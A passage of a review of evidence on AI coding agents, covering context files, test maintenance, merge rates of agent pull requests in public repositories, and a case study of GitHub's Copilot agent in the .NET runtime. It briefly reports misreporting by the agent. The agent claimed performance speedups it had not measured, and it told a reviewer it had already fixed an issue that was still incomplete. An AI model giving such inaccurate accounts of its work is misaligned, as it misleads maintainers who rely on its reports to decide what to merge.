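The obvious remedy is to write the conventions in the project's context file, which the harness loads in every session. This file is `AGENTS.md` for Codex and Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba, and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code.

FrontierCode's prompts include guidelines like those in such files. The jsonschema guidelines specify the command that compiles and formats the code, and they require shell tests to work without Bash and every new test to be registered in `test/CMakeLists.txt`. An agent could work out most of this by reading the project, but it might not look. Other files describe the project's architecture or error handling.

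A context file is a small part of what the model reads. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In a request from one Claude Code release, the user's one-sentence prompt made up 0.03 percent of the text, and most of the rest was the agent's own instructions and tool descriptions.

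These built-in instructions cover matters such as coding style and change between releases. A project's context file can repeat or contradict them, so the same file may work differently in another harness or after an update.

Controlled tests have found that context files have little effect on success. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working without a context file, with one written by a model using the agent's recommended method, and with one written by the project's developers. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Jarmak summarises what appears to be the same test, and reports that context files coding teams already used did not improve task success and raised the cost of running the models by roughly 20 percent, although the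 agents followed the instructions.

Part of the extra cost arises because the harness resends the prompt at every step. A 2,000-token file in the prompt adds 100,000 input tokens to a 50-step run, though providers usually charge less for text they have just processed. An instruction to run more checks also adds to the cost each time the agent follows it.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result on correctness and a more favourable one on effort. Two agents attempted 17 real tasks from three Python repositories, in 288 runs. Khatri detected no gain in correctness from context files, but could rule out only increases in the success rate larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

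Supplying the context file in the way Khatri calls selective did reduce how often agents needlessly ran the project's whole test suite. On a project whose tests take twenty minutes, that could matter more than the number of tokens used. The two experiments suggest different answers on whether a context file makes an agent cheaper, but they don't directly contradict each other, since one measured total cost and the other measured wasted test runs. Paixão and colleagues call the evidence on these files mixed and mention differences between agents as one proposed explanation.

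Both experiments are limited in what they can show about conventions because they judged success by tests, which seldom detect whether a change follows house style. A context file could lead an agent to use `to_cents`, and save a maintainer a round of review, without changing the resolve rate. A better experiment, which neither study ran, would give maintainers pairs of patches, one written with the file and one without, and ask which they would merge.

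FrontierCode provides only indirect evidence on whether written guidelines help. Every task includes the project's guidelines, and the best models still lose about half of the available score, so written rules aren't enough on their own, though agents might score even lower without them. In the `LOG_WARNING` task, the guidelines would not have helped, because they cover building, testing and formatting, and the fault was in the design.

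Jarmak suggests using context files for narrow rules that prevent a known failure, such as the one command that builds the project correctly, and maintaining them like any other configuration. This fits the results so far. Such a rule uses few tokens and can save an agent many failed attempts, whereas a general description of the architecture mostly repeats what the agent can read in the code.

### Keeping tests in step with the code

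Most projects expect a change to update the tests that it affects. Passing the existing tests isn't enough, because some may no longer check anything useful. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, sort the affected tests into three types, which the invoicing fix can illustrate:

- A breaking test fails after the change, such as one that expects the old total of 90.06.
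- A stale test still passes but no longer checks the new behaviour. A test that rounds the total to whole units before comparing it would accept both 90.06 and 90.05.
- A missing test is one that the project now needs, such as a test of a total that ends in an exact half.

The TEBench benchmark has 314 tasks from ten Java projects. Each task starts from a real commit, with the developers' code changes applied and their test changes left out. The agent has to work out which tests to repair or add, then make those changes without editing the program itself. The agent is told that the code has changed and that passing tests are not sufficient.

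Shang and colleagues compared the tests that each agent changed with the ones the developers had changed. Precision is the share of the agent's choices that match the developers', and recall is the share of the developers' choices that the agent found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest F1, at 49.4 percent, with precision of 43.4 percent and recall of 57.4 percent. The other six combinations of harness and model, which used Claude Code or the open-source OpenCode, had F1 scores between 45.7 and 49.3 percent.

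| Type of test | Tasks that include it | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 172 | 59.9% |
| Missing | 199 | 52.9% |
| Stale | 207 | 35.8% |

Stale tests were the most common type and the hardest for agents to find. The agents mostly ran the tests and repaired the ones that failed, but stale tests still pass. In one task from jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, a change altered where the library puts line breaks in its output. One existing test kept passing because it removed all line breaks before comparing the text. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted output.

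A simple program that lists every test calling the changed code doesn't solve the problem either. It found 66.1 percent of the affected tests, more than any agent, but only 2 percent of the tests it listed were relevant. The tests it missed depend on the changed code indirectly, for example through a chain of other functions.

The low scores partly reflect the use of developers' own test changes as the answer key. Developers don't always update every test that they should, and an agent that improves a different but equally relevant test gets no credit. Shang and colleagues conclude from the narrow range of scores that the task itself is hard for all agents, but the range could also be narrow because the developers' choices were partly arbitrary, which would limit every agent's score in the same way.

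The difference between types is more informative, because the same answer key applies to all three. All seven combinations had higher recall than precision. They changed many tests that the developers had left alone, and a maintainer would have to read and perhaps undo those changes.

Repairing a test was easier for agents than finding it. Their changes compiled and passed in most cases, scoring 87.7 to 99.2 percent on a scale that gives half credit for tests that compile but fail. Shang and colleagues found that the text of the edits overlapped with the developers' by only about half, but tests written differently can be just as good, so overlap is a poor measure of quality.

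### Mostly Python, JavaScript and Java

The evidence on conventions covers few languages. METR's four maintainers reviewed only Python code, and 15 of the 18 tasks in its earlier review were in JavaScript. Khatri's repositories are in Python, and so are the SWE-bench tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues used alongside their own benchmark. TEBench contains only Java.

FrontierCode covers the most languages. Lu and colleagues say its first version has three times as many as SWE-bench Pro, which would make about twelve, including C++. But the launch scores for both versions combine all languages, so they can't show whether agents follow conventions better in one than in another. None of these studies gives separate results for C, C#, Go, Rust, Ruby or PHP.

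Conventions probably cause more trouble in some languages than in others. METR's reviewers found formatting, linting or type problems in 11 of the 15 pull requests they read in 2025. Go's standard tools include a formatter that nearly all projects use, so an agent can fix its layout with one command. The formatter can't detect that the agent has written a second version of an existing helper, so Go maintainers would still have to check for that themselves.

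## Agents' pull requests in public repositories

Coding agents have opened millions of pull requests in public projects, and GitHub records what happened to each one. These records cover far more projects than METR's blind review by four maintainers. But nobody controlled which agent got which task, so a merge rate depends on the task and the project as well as the agent.

### The AIDev dataset

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset covering Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It grew from 456,000 pull requests in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) to 932,791 from 116,211 repositories in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). Russo counts 930,292 in the same repositories. Researchers mostly use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because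 it includes reviews, comments and the changed code. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Codex opened 21,799 of these, Copilot 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459.

An agent's pull request gets into AIDev only if it carries a recognisable trace. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists three kinds of trace, which are the agent's own bot account, labels added by the agent's platform, and notes in the commits (the saved steps of a project's history). Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, which are easy to spot. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work through the account of the developer who started them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) identified these three agents by branch names beginning with `codex/` or `cursor/`, or by the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". If a developer renames the branch or deletes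 the line, the agent's work looks like the developer's own.

A search of pull requests also misses agents whose work reaches a project in other ways. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched the commits of 180 million repositories. In the period that AIDev covers, 79 percent of the repositories with Claude Code commits had no Claude Code pull request in AIDev. By contrast, Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 recognisable commits. Projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's signature.

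The type of work also differs between the two records. Devin appears in both, and new features make up 45 percent of its labelled pull requests but 21 percent of its commits. Bug fixes make up 27 percent of the labelled pull requests and 46 percent of the commits. AIDev is therefore a poor guide to the work of developers who run an agent on their own machine and commit the result directly.

### Merge rates by agent and task

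The table shows the share of each agent's pull requests that projects merged. The first column is from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), which counts pull requests that were still open as not merged. The second is from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which excludes open pull requests. The third is calculated from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' counts for popular Python projects up to November 2025.

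| Author | All pull requests | Closed only | Closed only, Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| People | – | 82.6% | – |

Projects merged about 77 percent of the agents' closed pull requests, not far below the rate for people. Without Codex's pull requests, the figure falls to 58 percent, so any pooled figure from AIDev mostly reflects Codex.

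Codex's lead doesn't prove that it wrote better code, because people use the agents differently. When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, Copilot opens the pull request itself, so its failures are public. A Codex pull request comes from the account of the developer who started the run. That developer may have checked the results first and discarded the bad ones, which would keep many of Codex's failures private. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter had the strongest association with merging, for both agents' and people's pull requests.

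Merge rates also vary by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84 percent of agents' documentation changes, 79 percent of changes to automated checks and 74 percent of build changes, but only 64 percent of bug fixes and 55 percent of performance improvements. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap and notes that projects may review documentation less strictly.

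Some of the differences in merge rates between tasks come from the mix of agents. Projects merged about 79 percent of the pull requests that add or change tests and about 65 percent of the bug fixes. Codex opened 86 percent of the test pull requests but only 54 percent of the fixes, and its merge rates were 84 percent for tests and 82 percent for fixes. The other four agents together had rates of about 45 and 46 percent. The 14-point gap nearly disappears when Codex and the other agents are counted separately. The mix of agents can distort comparisons between languages in the same way.

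### Why projects turn pull requests down

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. Of these, 228 had received no meaningful response from a person. Another 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed the project's build or tests. Reviewers found the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only pull requests with at least one human comment, in projects with at least 500 stars. Of 353 rejections, 35.7 percent were clear failures by the agent, 31.2 percent had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1 percent had no visible reason.

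Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests from each agent and 109 from people. They found no stated reason for 69.0 percent of the agents' rejections and 62.4 percent of the people's. Their share of unexplained rejections is higher than the other two teams' partly because they relied on the discussion, while the other teams also counted a failing automated check as a reason. In all three studies, most rejections don't point to a specific fault in the code.

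Some reasons for closing a pull request are specific to one agent. Devin can close its own pull requests when nobody responds for a week, and inactivity accounted for 32.1 percent of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Seven of Claude Code's 109 rejected pull requests were too large to review, compared with none of the 109 rejected pull requests by people. Some agent pull requests were experiments that their authors never meant to merge. All of these reasons lower an agent's merge rate, but none depends on how well the agent writes code in the language.

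A merged pull request may still have needed changes during review. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 15.4 percent of them, reviewers either added their own commits or asked for changes, which the agent then made. This happened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167.

### Merge rates by programming language

Few studies compare merge rates by language. The clearest figures are a by-product of *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), which covers the four most common languages in the curated subset. The table's last column includes only pull requests that import at least one library.

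| Language | Repositories | Pull requests | Pull requests per repository | Merged | Merged, with an import |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 242 | 10,107 | 42 | 82.7% | 72.1% |
| Python | 530 | 7,190 | 14 | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 840 | 7,480 | 9 | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| C# | 220 | 1,983 | 9 | 57.8% | 51.8% |

Go has the highest merge rate here, although agents did worse on Go than on most other languages in four of the five benchmarks of real issues. The merge rates are weaker evidence about the language, because Twist and Zhang, who were studying libraries, didn't adjust them for the agent, the task or the repository.

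The mix of agents alone could produce gaps this large. If language made no difference and every pull request came from either Codex, with an overall merge rate of 82.6 percent, or Copilot, with 43.0 percent, a language in which Codex opened nearly all the pull requests would match Go's rate. One in which Codex opened 41 percent would match the rate for TypeScript and JavaScript. Twist and Zhang don't break the agents down by language, so their figures can't be used to measure how much of the gap comes from the mix of agents.

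Go also has 42 pull requests per repository, three times as many as Python, so a few very active projects that merge nearly everything could raise its rate. Go changes may also have been simpler, since only 12.6 percent of them imported a library, compared with 38 to 46 percent in the other languages. Among pull requests that import a library, Go's lead over TypeScript and JavaScript shrinks from 23.5 to 18.8 points, and the ranking stays the same.

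Comparing the same agent inside and outside Python removes one of these problems. In the earlier table of merge rates by agent, Codex, Claude Code and Copilot had rates 4 to 14 percentage points higher in Python projects than in the whole curated subset, while Cursor's and Devin's were 21 and 18 points lower. The two columns cover different periods and repositories, but they show no sign of a general Python advantage.

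*On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) reports that acceptance of agents' pull requests in Android projects varied by task, from 100 percent for interface translations to much lower rates for new features and restructuring. In iOS projects, the differences between tasks could have been due to chance, but there may have been too few pull requests to detect a real difference. These results therefore don't show that either platform is easier for agents.

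These studies give no usable merge rates for Rust, Java, C or C++. Rust was the fifth most common language, but Twist and Zhang dropped it because they couldn't tell a project's internal packages from outside libraries.

### How much depends on the repository

Russo used a multilevel model to estimate how much of the variation in agents' results lies between repositories. The outcome is the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it, and the model has the form

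log(1 + hours) = baseline + known features + repository offset + remaining variation.

The known features include the size of the change, the agent, and the project's language and popularity. The repository offset is how much slower or faster a project is than these features predict. If τ² is the variance of the offsets and σ² is the variance among pull requests in the same repository, the share that lies between repositories is

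ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where ICC stands for intraclass correlation.

Russo illustrates this with two imaginary repositories. The three pull requests in A wait 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the three in B wait 20, 40 and 80 hours. The natural logarithms of these waits are 0, 0.69 and 1.39 for A, and 3.00, 3.69 and 4.38 for B. The variance within each repository is 0.48, and the variance between the two repositories' means, 0.69 and 3.69, is 4.49. If we ignore the correction that a fitted model makes for small samples, the ICC is 4.49 / (4.49 + 0.48), so differences between repositories account for about 90% of the variance in the logarithms of the waits.

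Russo then imagines two repositories with the same typical waits but a much wider spread, so that the longest wait in each is 50 times the shortest. For example, the waits might be 17 minutes, 2 hours and 14 hours in A, and 6, 40 and 283 hours in B. The variance between the repositories is still 4.49, but the variance within them rises to 3.83, and the ICC falls to 0.54. Two groups can therefore have different ICCs even when the repositories differ equally in both, so Russo reports both variances.

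The 39 percent given earlier for agents' pull requests in 392 repositories is an ICC of this kind. Russo then compared agents' and people's pull requests in 280 repositories, using a narrower sample and only features available for both groups:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between repositories | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Variance within repositories | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The variance in waiting time between repositories is 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's, with a 95 percent interval of 1.41 to 2.18. If the typical wait is 10 hours, an agent's pull request would wait about 28 hours in a repository one standard deviation slower than average, and a person's would wait about 22. Rejection also varied more between repositories for agents.

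The ratio depends on the method, but it stayed above 1 in every version that used logarithms or ranks. Its cause is uncertain. Pull request size also varied more between repositories for agents than for people. Authors choose the size before review, so some of the difference may arise before a maintainer sees the change. Most of the 392 repositories had pull requests from only one agent, which makes it hard to separate the agent's effect from the project's.

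In the larger sample, the known features of the pull request, the agent and the repository, including language, together explained only 41 percent of the variance in waiting time between repositories. Two Python projects can therefore handle agents' pull requests very differently, and a language's average depends heavily on which projects are in the sample.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts to make software faster, drawn from a newer AIDev release with 2.7 million pull requests from six agents. Repositories that had merged few of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33 percent of these fixes, compared with 84 percent for repositories that had merged most of them. The type of inefficiency, the tests and the measurements in the pull request did not distinguish accepted fixes from rejected ones.

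### After the merge

A merged change may still need repairs or have to be undone. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (September 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests: the curated subset plus 4,027 by people. For 90 days, Kraishan tracked the most heavily changed file in each of 26,283 merged pull requests, counting later commits to it and looking for messages that mentioned a revert (a commit that undoes an earlier change).

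| Author | Merged pull requests followed | With a revert | Median lines changed, all pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 52 |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

In Kraishan's study, only Codex's and Devin's revert rates differed from people's by more than chance would explain. The method probably overstates reverts for both agents and people, because a revert in the same file may undo somebody else's change. If it counts unrelated reverts, files that change often will show higher revert rates regardless of who changed them. Khosravani and Mockus studied commits instead of pull requests and found that only 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 percent of people's in the same projects were reverted.

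Codex's low rate may also come from the repositories it worked in. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests. Those repositories contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, so at least 8,000 of the merged Codex pull requests came from other repositories, some of which may rarely revert anything.

Kraishan's measure of later maintenance is

churn = 100 × follow-up commits / changed lines.

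Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this gap comes from size, since Claude Code's pull requests were almost ten times as large. If a 495-line change and a 52-line change each lead to three follow-up commits, their scores are 0.6 and 5.8. The raw number of follow-up commits was only slightly lower for Claude Code than for people, and Copilot had the fewest.

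None of the five agents produced code that clearly needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's code did. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues similarly compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests in Python projects with 2,275 by people, and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. These results are encouraging for the changes that projects accepted in 2025, but 90 days may be too short to reveal problems that appear only when someone next builds on the code.

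Qi and colleagues tested 30 of the merged performance fixes by running them. Eighteen achieved the claimed speedup, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered.

### How the records can mislead about a language

People may give agents different kinds of tasks in different languages. Suppose an agent gets 80 percent of small fixes and 40 percent of new features merged, whatever the language. If small fixes make up three-quarters of its work in one language and a quarter in another, its merge rates will be 70 and 50 percent. The second language will look much harder, even though the agent is equally good at both.

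Data on pull requests also leaves out failures that happen before one is opened. A developer whose agent can't get a C++ project to compile may give up without opening a pull request, in which case the merge rate overstates how well agents do in C++. A quick build and a strict compiler may also hide failures, because the agent can fix its mistakes before anyone sees them. That would be a real advantage of the language, but a higher merge rate could also come from easier tasks.

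Many merges also involve little or no review. Russo found that 57.7 percent of the merged agent pull requests in the curated subset were merged within six minutes. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6 percent of the agents' were merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of people's. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, found that 90.6 percent of the curated pull requests had no review comments, including 98.2 percent of Codex's.

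Some of these developers may be accepting their own agent's work. In Russo's comparison, project owners or members started at least 43.8 percent of the agent pull requests and 27.8 percent of the human ones. If one language has more small projects where developers merge their own agents' work, its merge rate will be higher even if the code is no better. Strict review lowers the merge rate, so it can make agents look worse in languages whose projects require it.

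The curated subset also ends in July 2025, so its merge rates come from models that the companies have since replaced several times. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merge rates stayed fairly stable between a repository's first and last agent pull requests, but their data end in November 2025. Newer models may have narrowed the gaps between languages. Developers may also have started giving agents harder work, which would keep merge rates flat even as the agents improved.

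## Ten months of agent pull requests in the .NET runtime

Merge rates pooled over thousands of projects mix different agents, tasks and maintainers, whereas the dotnet/runtime repository has a public record of one agent's work in one large codebase. The repository contains the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs written in C# and related languages. Its roughly 14 million lines, mostly C# and C++, have to work on Windows, Linux, macOS and phones.

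The agent is GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works on a cloud machine from an assigned issue or a typed request. *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026) covers the period from 19 May 2025, when the agent launched, to 22 March 2026. Toub is an engineer on the .NET team, and the post appeared on Microsoft's blog. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so there is reason to be cautious about the post's interpretations, but anyone can check its counts against the public pull requests.

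### Merged, closed and reverted

Maintainers started 878 pull requests with the agent. They merged 535, closed 253 without merging and left 90 open. Excluding the open ones, the success rate is 67.9 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for Microsoft's own developers and 79.7 percent for outside contributors.

The 19-point gap between the agent and Microsoft's developers doesn't measure a difference in skill. Maintainers gave the agent narrower tasks than they usually choose for themselves, which should raise its rate. But all its failed attempts are public, while a person can drop a bad idea before opening a pull request. In 56 of the closed pull requests, the agent changed nothing, for example because the maintainer had second thoughts or the problem was already fixed. Without those, the agent's rate is 73.1 percent.

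Toub had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the closed pull requests by reason. In 41 of them, the agent had taken a wrong approach. The largest group, 112, expired after 30 days without a review, which Toub blames on the team's backlog. Excluding the expired pull requests instead would raise the rate to 79.1 percent. That is probably too high, since a maintainer may glance at a draft, find it discouraging, and let it expire.

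The team later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6 percent), compared with 33 of 4,251 by everyone else (0.8 percent). The Wilson interval for the agent's rate is 0.2 to 1.6 percent, so its changes could be somewhat safer or riskier than the rest. Revert counts also exclude milder problems. In one case, the agent correctly fixed a reported bug in the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text. The developer who had reported the bug then found more variations of it, and the team needed a second pull request.

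### Results by size and task

| Lines changed | Merged | Closed without merging | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56 | 0% |
| 1–10 | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| 11–50 | 150 | 45 | 77% |
| 51–100 | 78 | 26 | 75% |
| 101–500 | 126 | 71 | 64% |
| 501–1,000 | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| More than 1,000 | 23 | 9 | 72% |

Small changes did best. Toub thinks the largest changes did better than the middle group because they were mostly well-defined mechanical work, such as moving the project to a new version of Unicode. The difference could also be due to chance, because 23 of the 32 largest changes succeeded, which gives a confidence interval of 55 to 84 percent.

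The kind of task made a bigger difference:

| Task | Success rate | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 84.7% | 77 |
| Testing | 75.6% | 99 |
| Refactoring | 69.7% | 86 |
| Bug fix | 69.4% | 317 |
| Documentation | 68.1% | 52 |
| Update or upgrade | 67.4% | 44 |
| New feature | 64.5% | 131 |
| Performance | 54.5% | 46 |
| Other | 11.5% | 26 |

Even the cleanup tasks needed supervision. One was to remove compile-time settings that no longer had any effect, a change that touched 112 files. The agent searched only part of the repository and missed many uses in the tests until Toub told it to search everywhere. In a testing task, Toub asked for tests that covered as close to 100 percent of a cryptography library as possible. The agent stopped at 71.8 percent, and four more requests raised coverage to only 75.1 percent.

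Tests made up 65.7 percent of the lines in the agent's merged changes, compared with 49.9 percent in a sample of merged changes by people. Toub warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that expect existing wrong behaviour. A later fix would fail those tests and look like a mistake.

The agent did worst on performance work, partly because it claimed speedups it had not measured. The problem is common. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that agents' performance pull requests rely more on reasoning about the code and less on benchmarks than people's do, though agents' use of benchmarks is growing. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes for which the agent had reported a measurement, and confirmed the claimed improvement in only six. Across public projects, maintainers merged 50 percent of Copilot's performance fixes, close to the .NET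 figure.

The .NET team requires measurements before merging any performance change, whoever wrote it. It has since given the agent instructions for calling a benchmarking bot, which runs the code on dedicated machines and returns the results. In one pull request the results were disappointing, and the agent worked out why its approach was flawed and tried another. The team closed that pull request too, but the measurements had prevented a useless change from being merged.

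### Success by month and the missing build

| Month | Pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 24 | 41.7% |
| June | 13 | 69.2% |
| July | 23 | 69.6% |
| August | 36 | 60.0% |
| September | 16 | 62.5% |
| October | 86 | 58.8% |
| November | 75 | 69.0% |
| December | 87 | 72.4% |
| January 2026 | 182 | 71.2% |
| February | 196 | 69.7% |
| March, to the 22nd | 140 | 72.1% |

In the first weeks, the agent couldn't build the project, so it submitted code it had never compiled. By default, a firewall blocked most outside addresses, including those that supply .NET's packages, and the repository had no file listing the commands to use. A pull request about Unicode on iOS drew over a hundred comments, many of them hostile, and the team eventually locked the discussion and never merged the code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes a critic of another early pull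 request, also never merged, who complained that the agent had added a check to avoid a fault and then tested the check, without looking for the cause.

The team then opened the firewall to the package servers, wrote an instruction file and added setup steps that built the project before the agent started work. A full build can take more than 20 minutes, and the agent had been running out of time. The success rate was 38.1 percent for pull requests from before the first of these changes and 69 percent for later ones. Toub concludes from this that "preparation matters more than the model".

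The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 38.1 percent appears to be only 8 successes out of 21, with a confidence interval of 21 to 59 percent. The later group also covers ten months in which GitHub introduced newer models and the team learned which tasks to assign. A fairer comparison uses only the next four months, June to September, when the success rate was about 64 percent. Such a large increase so soon after the changes suggests that being able to build the code mattered a great deal. The smaller rise to about 71 percent in 2026 could come from newer models, further instructions or better choices of task, and the monthly figures can't separate these causes.

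The instruction file kept growing. One rule gives the build command to run before editing library code. Another forbids tests that check the exact wording of an error message, because the message may appear in Japanese on a Japanese system. A third discourages exposing a library's internal functions just to test them, since other code may come to depend on them. Toub reports fewer such mistakes after each addition. Controlled experiments elsewhere found that context files had little effect on success, but the agents in those experiments could already compile code, while the .NET agent at first could not.

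### Two issues from one Saturday

In October 2025, Toub assigned more than 20 old issues to the agent from a phone during a child's birthday party. One was a bug involving regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `^(A)(\s)` looks for an A at the start of a text, followed by a space, line break or similar character, and should return the two characters separately. When the text was an A followed by a line break, one of .NET's pattern-matching engines found the match but returned two empty results.

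The agent traced the fault to how this engine treats a line break at the end of a text. The engine gives that line break a special code to support the symbol `\Z`, which means "at the end, or just before a final line break". It did this even for patterns without `\Z`, and the special code disrupted the step that works out which characters belong to which piece. The agent added a condition that restricts the special code to patterns with `\Z`.

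Toub describes the result as a one-line fix that took five minutes to review, for a bug that could have taken a person hours or a day to find. The pull request's page on GitHub (2025) shows more human involvement than this suggests. Toub's instructions named an earlier change as the likely source of the bug, which probably narrowed the search. Five days after the first version, a reviewer listed two patterns that still returned nothing. When asked to investigate, the agent replied that it had already fixed the issue. It changed a second method only after Toub pasted the reviewer's comment into the request. The reviewer then named another pattern to test, and Toub had to paste that comment too, because the agent couldn't see it.

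The final description lists changes to two methods and 29,315 passing functional tests. Toub merged the pull request on 17 October. The agent found the cause, but someone who knew the engine had to show that the first fix was incomplete.

Another issue from that day asked for an internal function to use BCrypt, a cryptography library built into Windows, to compute SHA-1 hashes (short fingerprints of data). The agent's first version scattered Windows-only conditions through shared code, and the agent needed several rounds of feedback to move the Windows code into its own file. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which needed a separate investigation. After more than 20 commits, the team closed the pull request.

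Toub takes this as evidence that the agent is poor at architecture, such as foreseeing how a design affects other platforms. But the agent ran on Linux and couldn't test the Windows code it was writing, whereas in the regular-expression case it could run every relevant test. The lack of testing may also explain the difference.

### How much people contributed

Maintainers added their own commits to 52 percent of the agent's merged pull requests, while only 10 percent of people's merged pull requests contained commits by somebody else. Peralta and colleagues found reviewers' commits in 16 of 49 (33 percent) merged Copilot pull requests from popular projects, so the .NET maintainers seem to add commits more often than most.

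The success rate was 86.2 percent for pull requests with a human commit and 55.1 percent for those without. The commits probably didn't cause all of that difference, since maintainers have little reason to repair a change they intend to reject. Thirty percent of the merged pull requests needed no new commits after the first human comment.

The agent's merged pull requests received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for people's. Toub once opened nine pull requests from his phone during a flight, and estimates that they created five to nine hours of work for reviewers. Three were still open a week later, though seven of the nine eventually merged. Toub and one other maintainer wrote 36 percent of the human feedback on the agent's work, so a project without reviewers like them might see a lower success rate or let more mistakes through.

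### C# libraries and native C++

The post gives success rates for eight areas of .NET's libraries, which are mostly in C#. They range from 70.6 percent for the JSON library (28 pull requests) to 90.0 percent for the library that lets C# call native code (11 pull requests). Regular expressions, where Toub has assigned some complex optimisations, reached 82.6 percent. All eight rates are above the overall 67.9 percent, so the remaining areas must average below that. The samples are small, and 9 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from 60 to 98 percent.

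Toub gives no success rate for C++. The raw data include figures for CoreCLR, the part of the runtime that executes programs and contains most of the C++ code, but Toub calls them "deceptively high" because maintainers assigned only a few carefully chosen tasks there. The data therefore can't show how much worse the agent does in C++ than in C#, or even that fewer of its changes are merged.

The team's experience does point in that direction. In C++, the agent made more mistakes with memory and which part of the program owns it, and it left out the conditions that restrict code to one platform. The C# compiler catches more errors of this kind. The runtime also avoids C++'s standard library, so much of the ordinary C++ that models have learned can't be used there.

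Part of the difficulty comes from the platforms rather than the language. Much of the C++ exists in separate versions for each operating system and processor type, and the agent could compile and test only on Linux. Microsoft (2025) mentions the same limit in its advice to .NET developers whose projects need Windows or macOS builds. When the project's automatic checks failed on another system, a maintainer had to pass the error back to the agent. Windows-specific C# code had the same problem, and the team usually did not assign such issues to the cloud agent.

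### Older and newer repositories

Toub also counted the agent's pull requests in six other .NET repositories over the same period. The share column shows the proportion of each repository's pull requests that came from the agent.

| Repository | Contents | Lines | Agent's pull requests | Share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| extensions | Newer libraries, including ones for AI | 0.5 million | 127 | 22% | 79.7% |
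| csharp-sdk | Library for connecting AI models to tools, begun in 2025 | 0.1 million | 182 | 34% | 77.3% |
| roslyn | C# and Visual Basic compilers, decades old | 9.5 million | 263 | 9% | 74.7% |
| aspnetcore | Web framework | 2.7 million | 254 | 14% | 71.2% |
| efcore | Database library | 1.8 million | 129 | 11% | 69.2% |
| runtime | Core of .NET | 14.2 million | 878 | 14% | 67.9% |
| aspire | Tools for cloud applications, begun in 2023 | 2.3 million | 1,130 | 32% | 64.8% |

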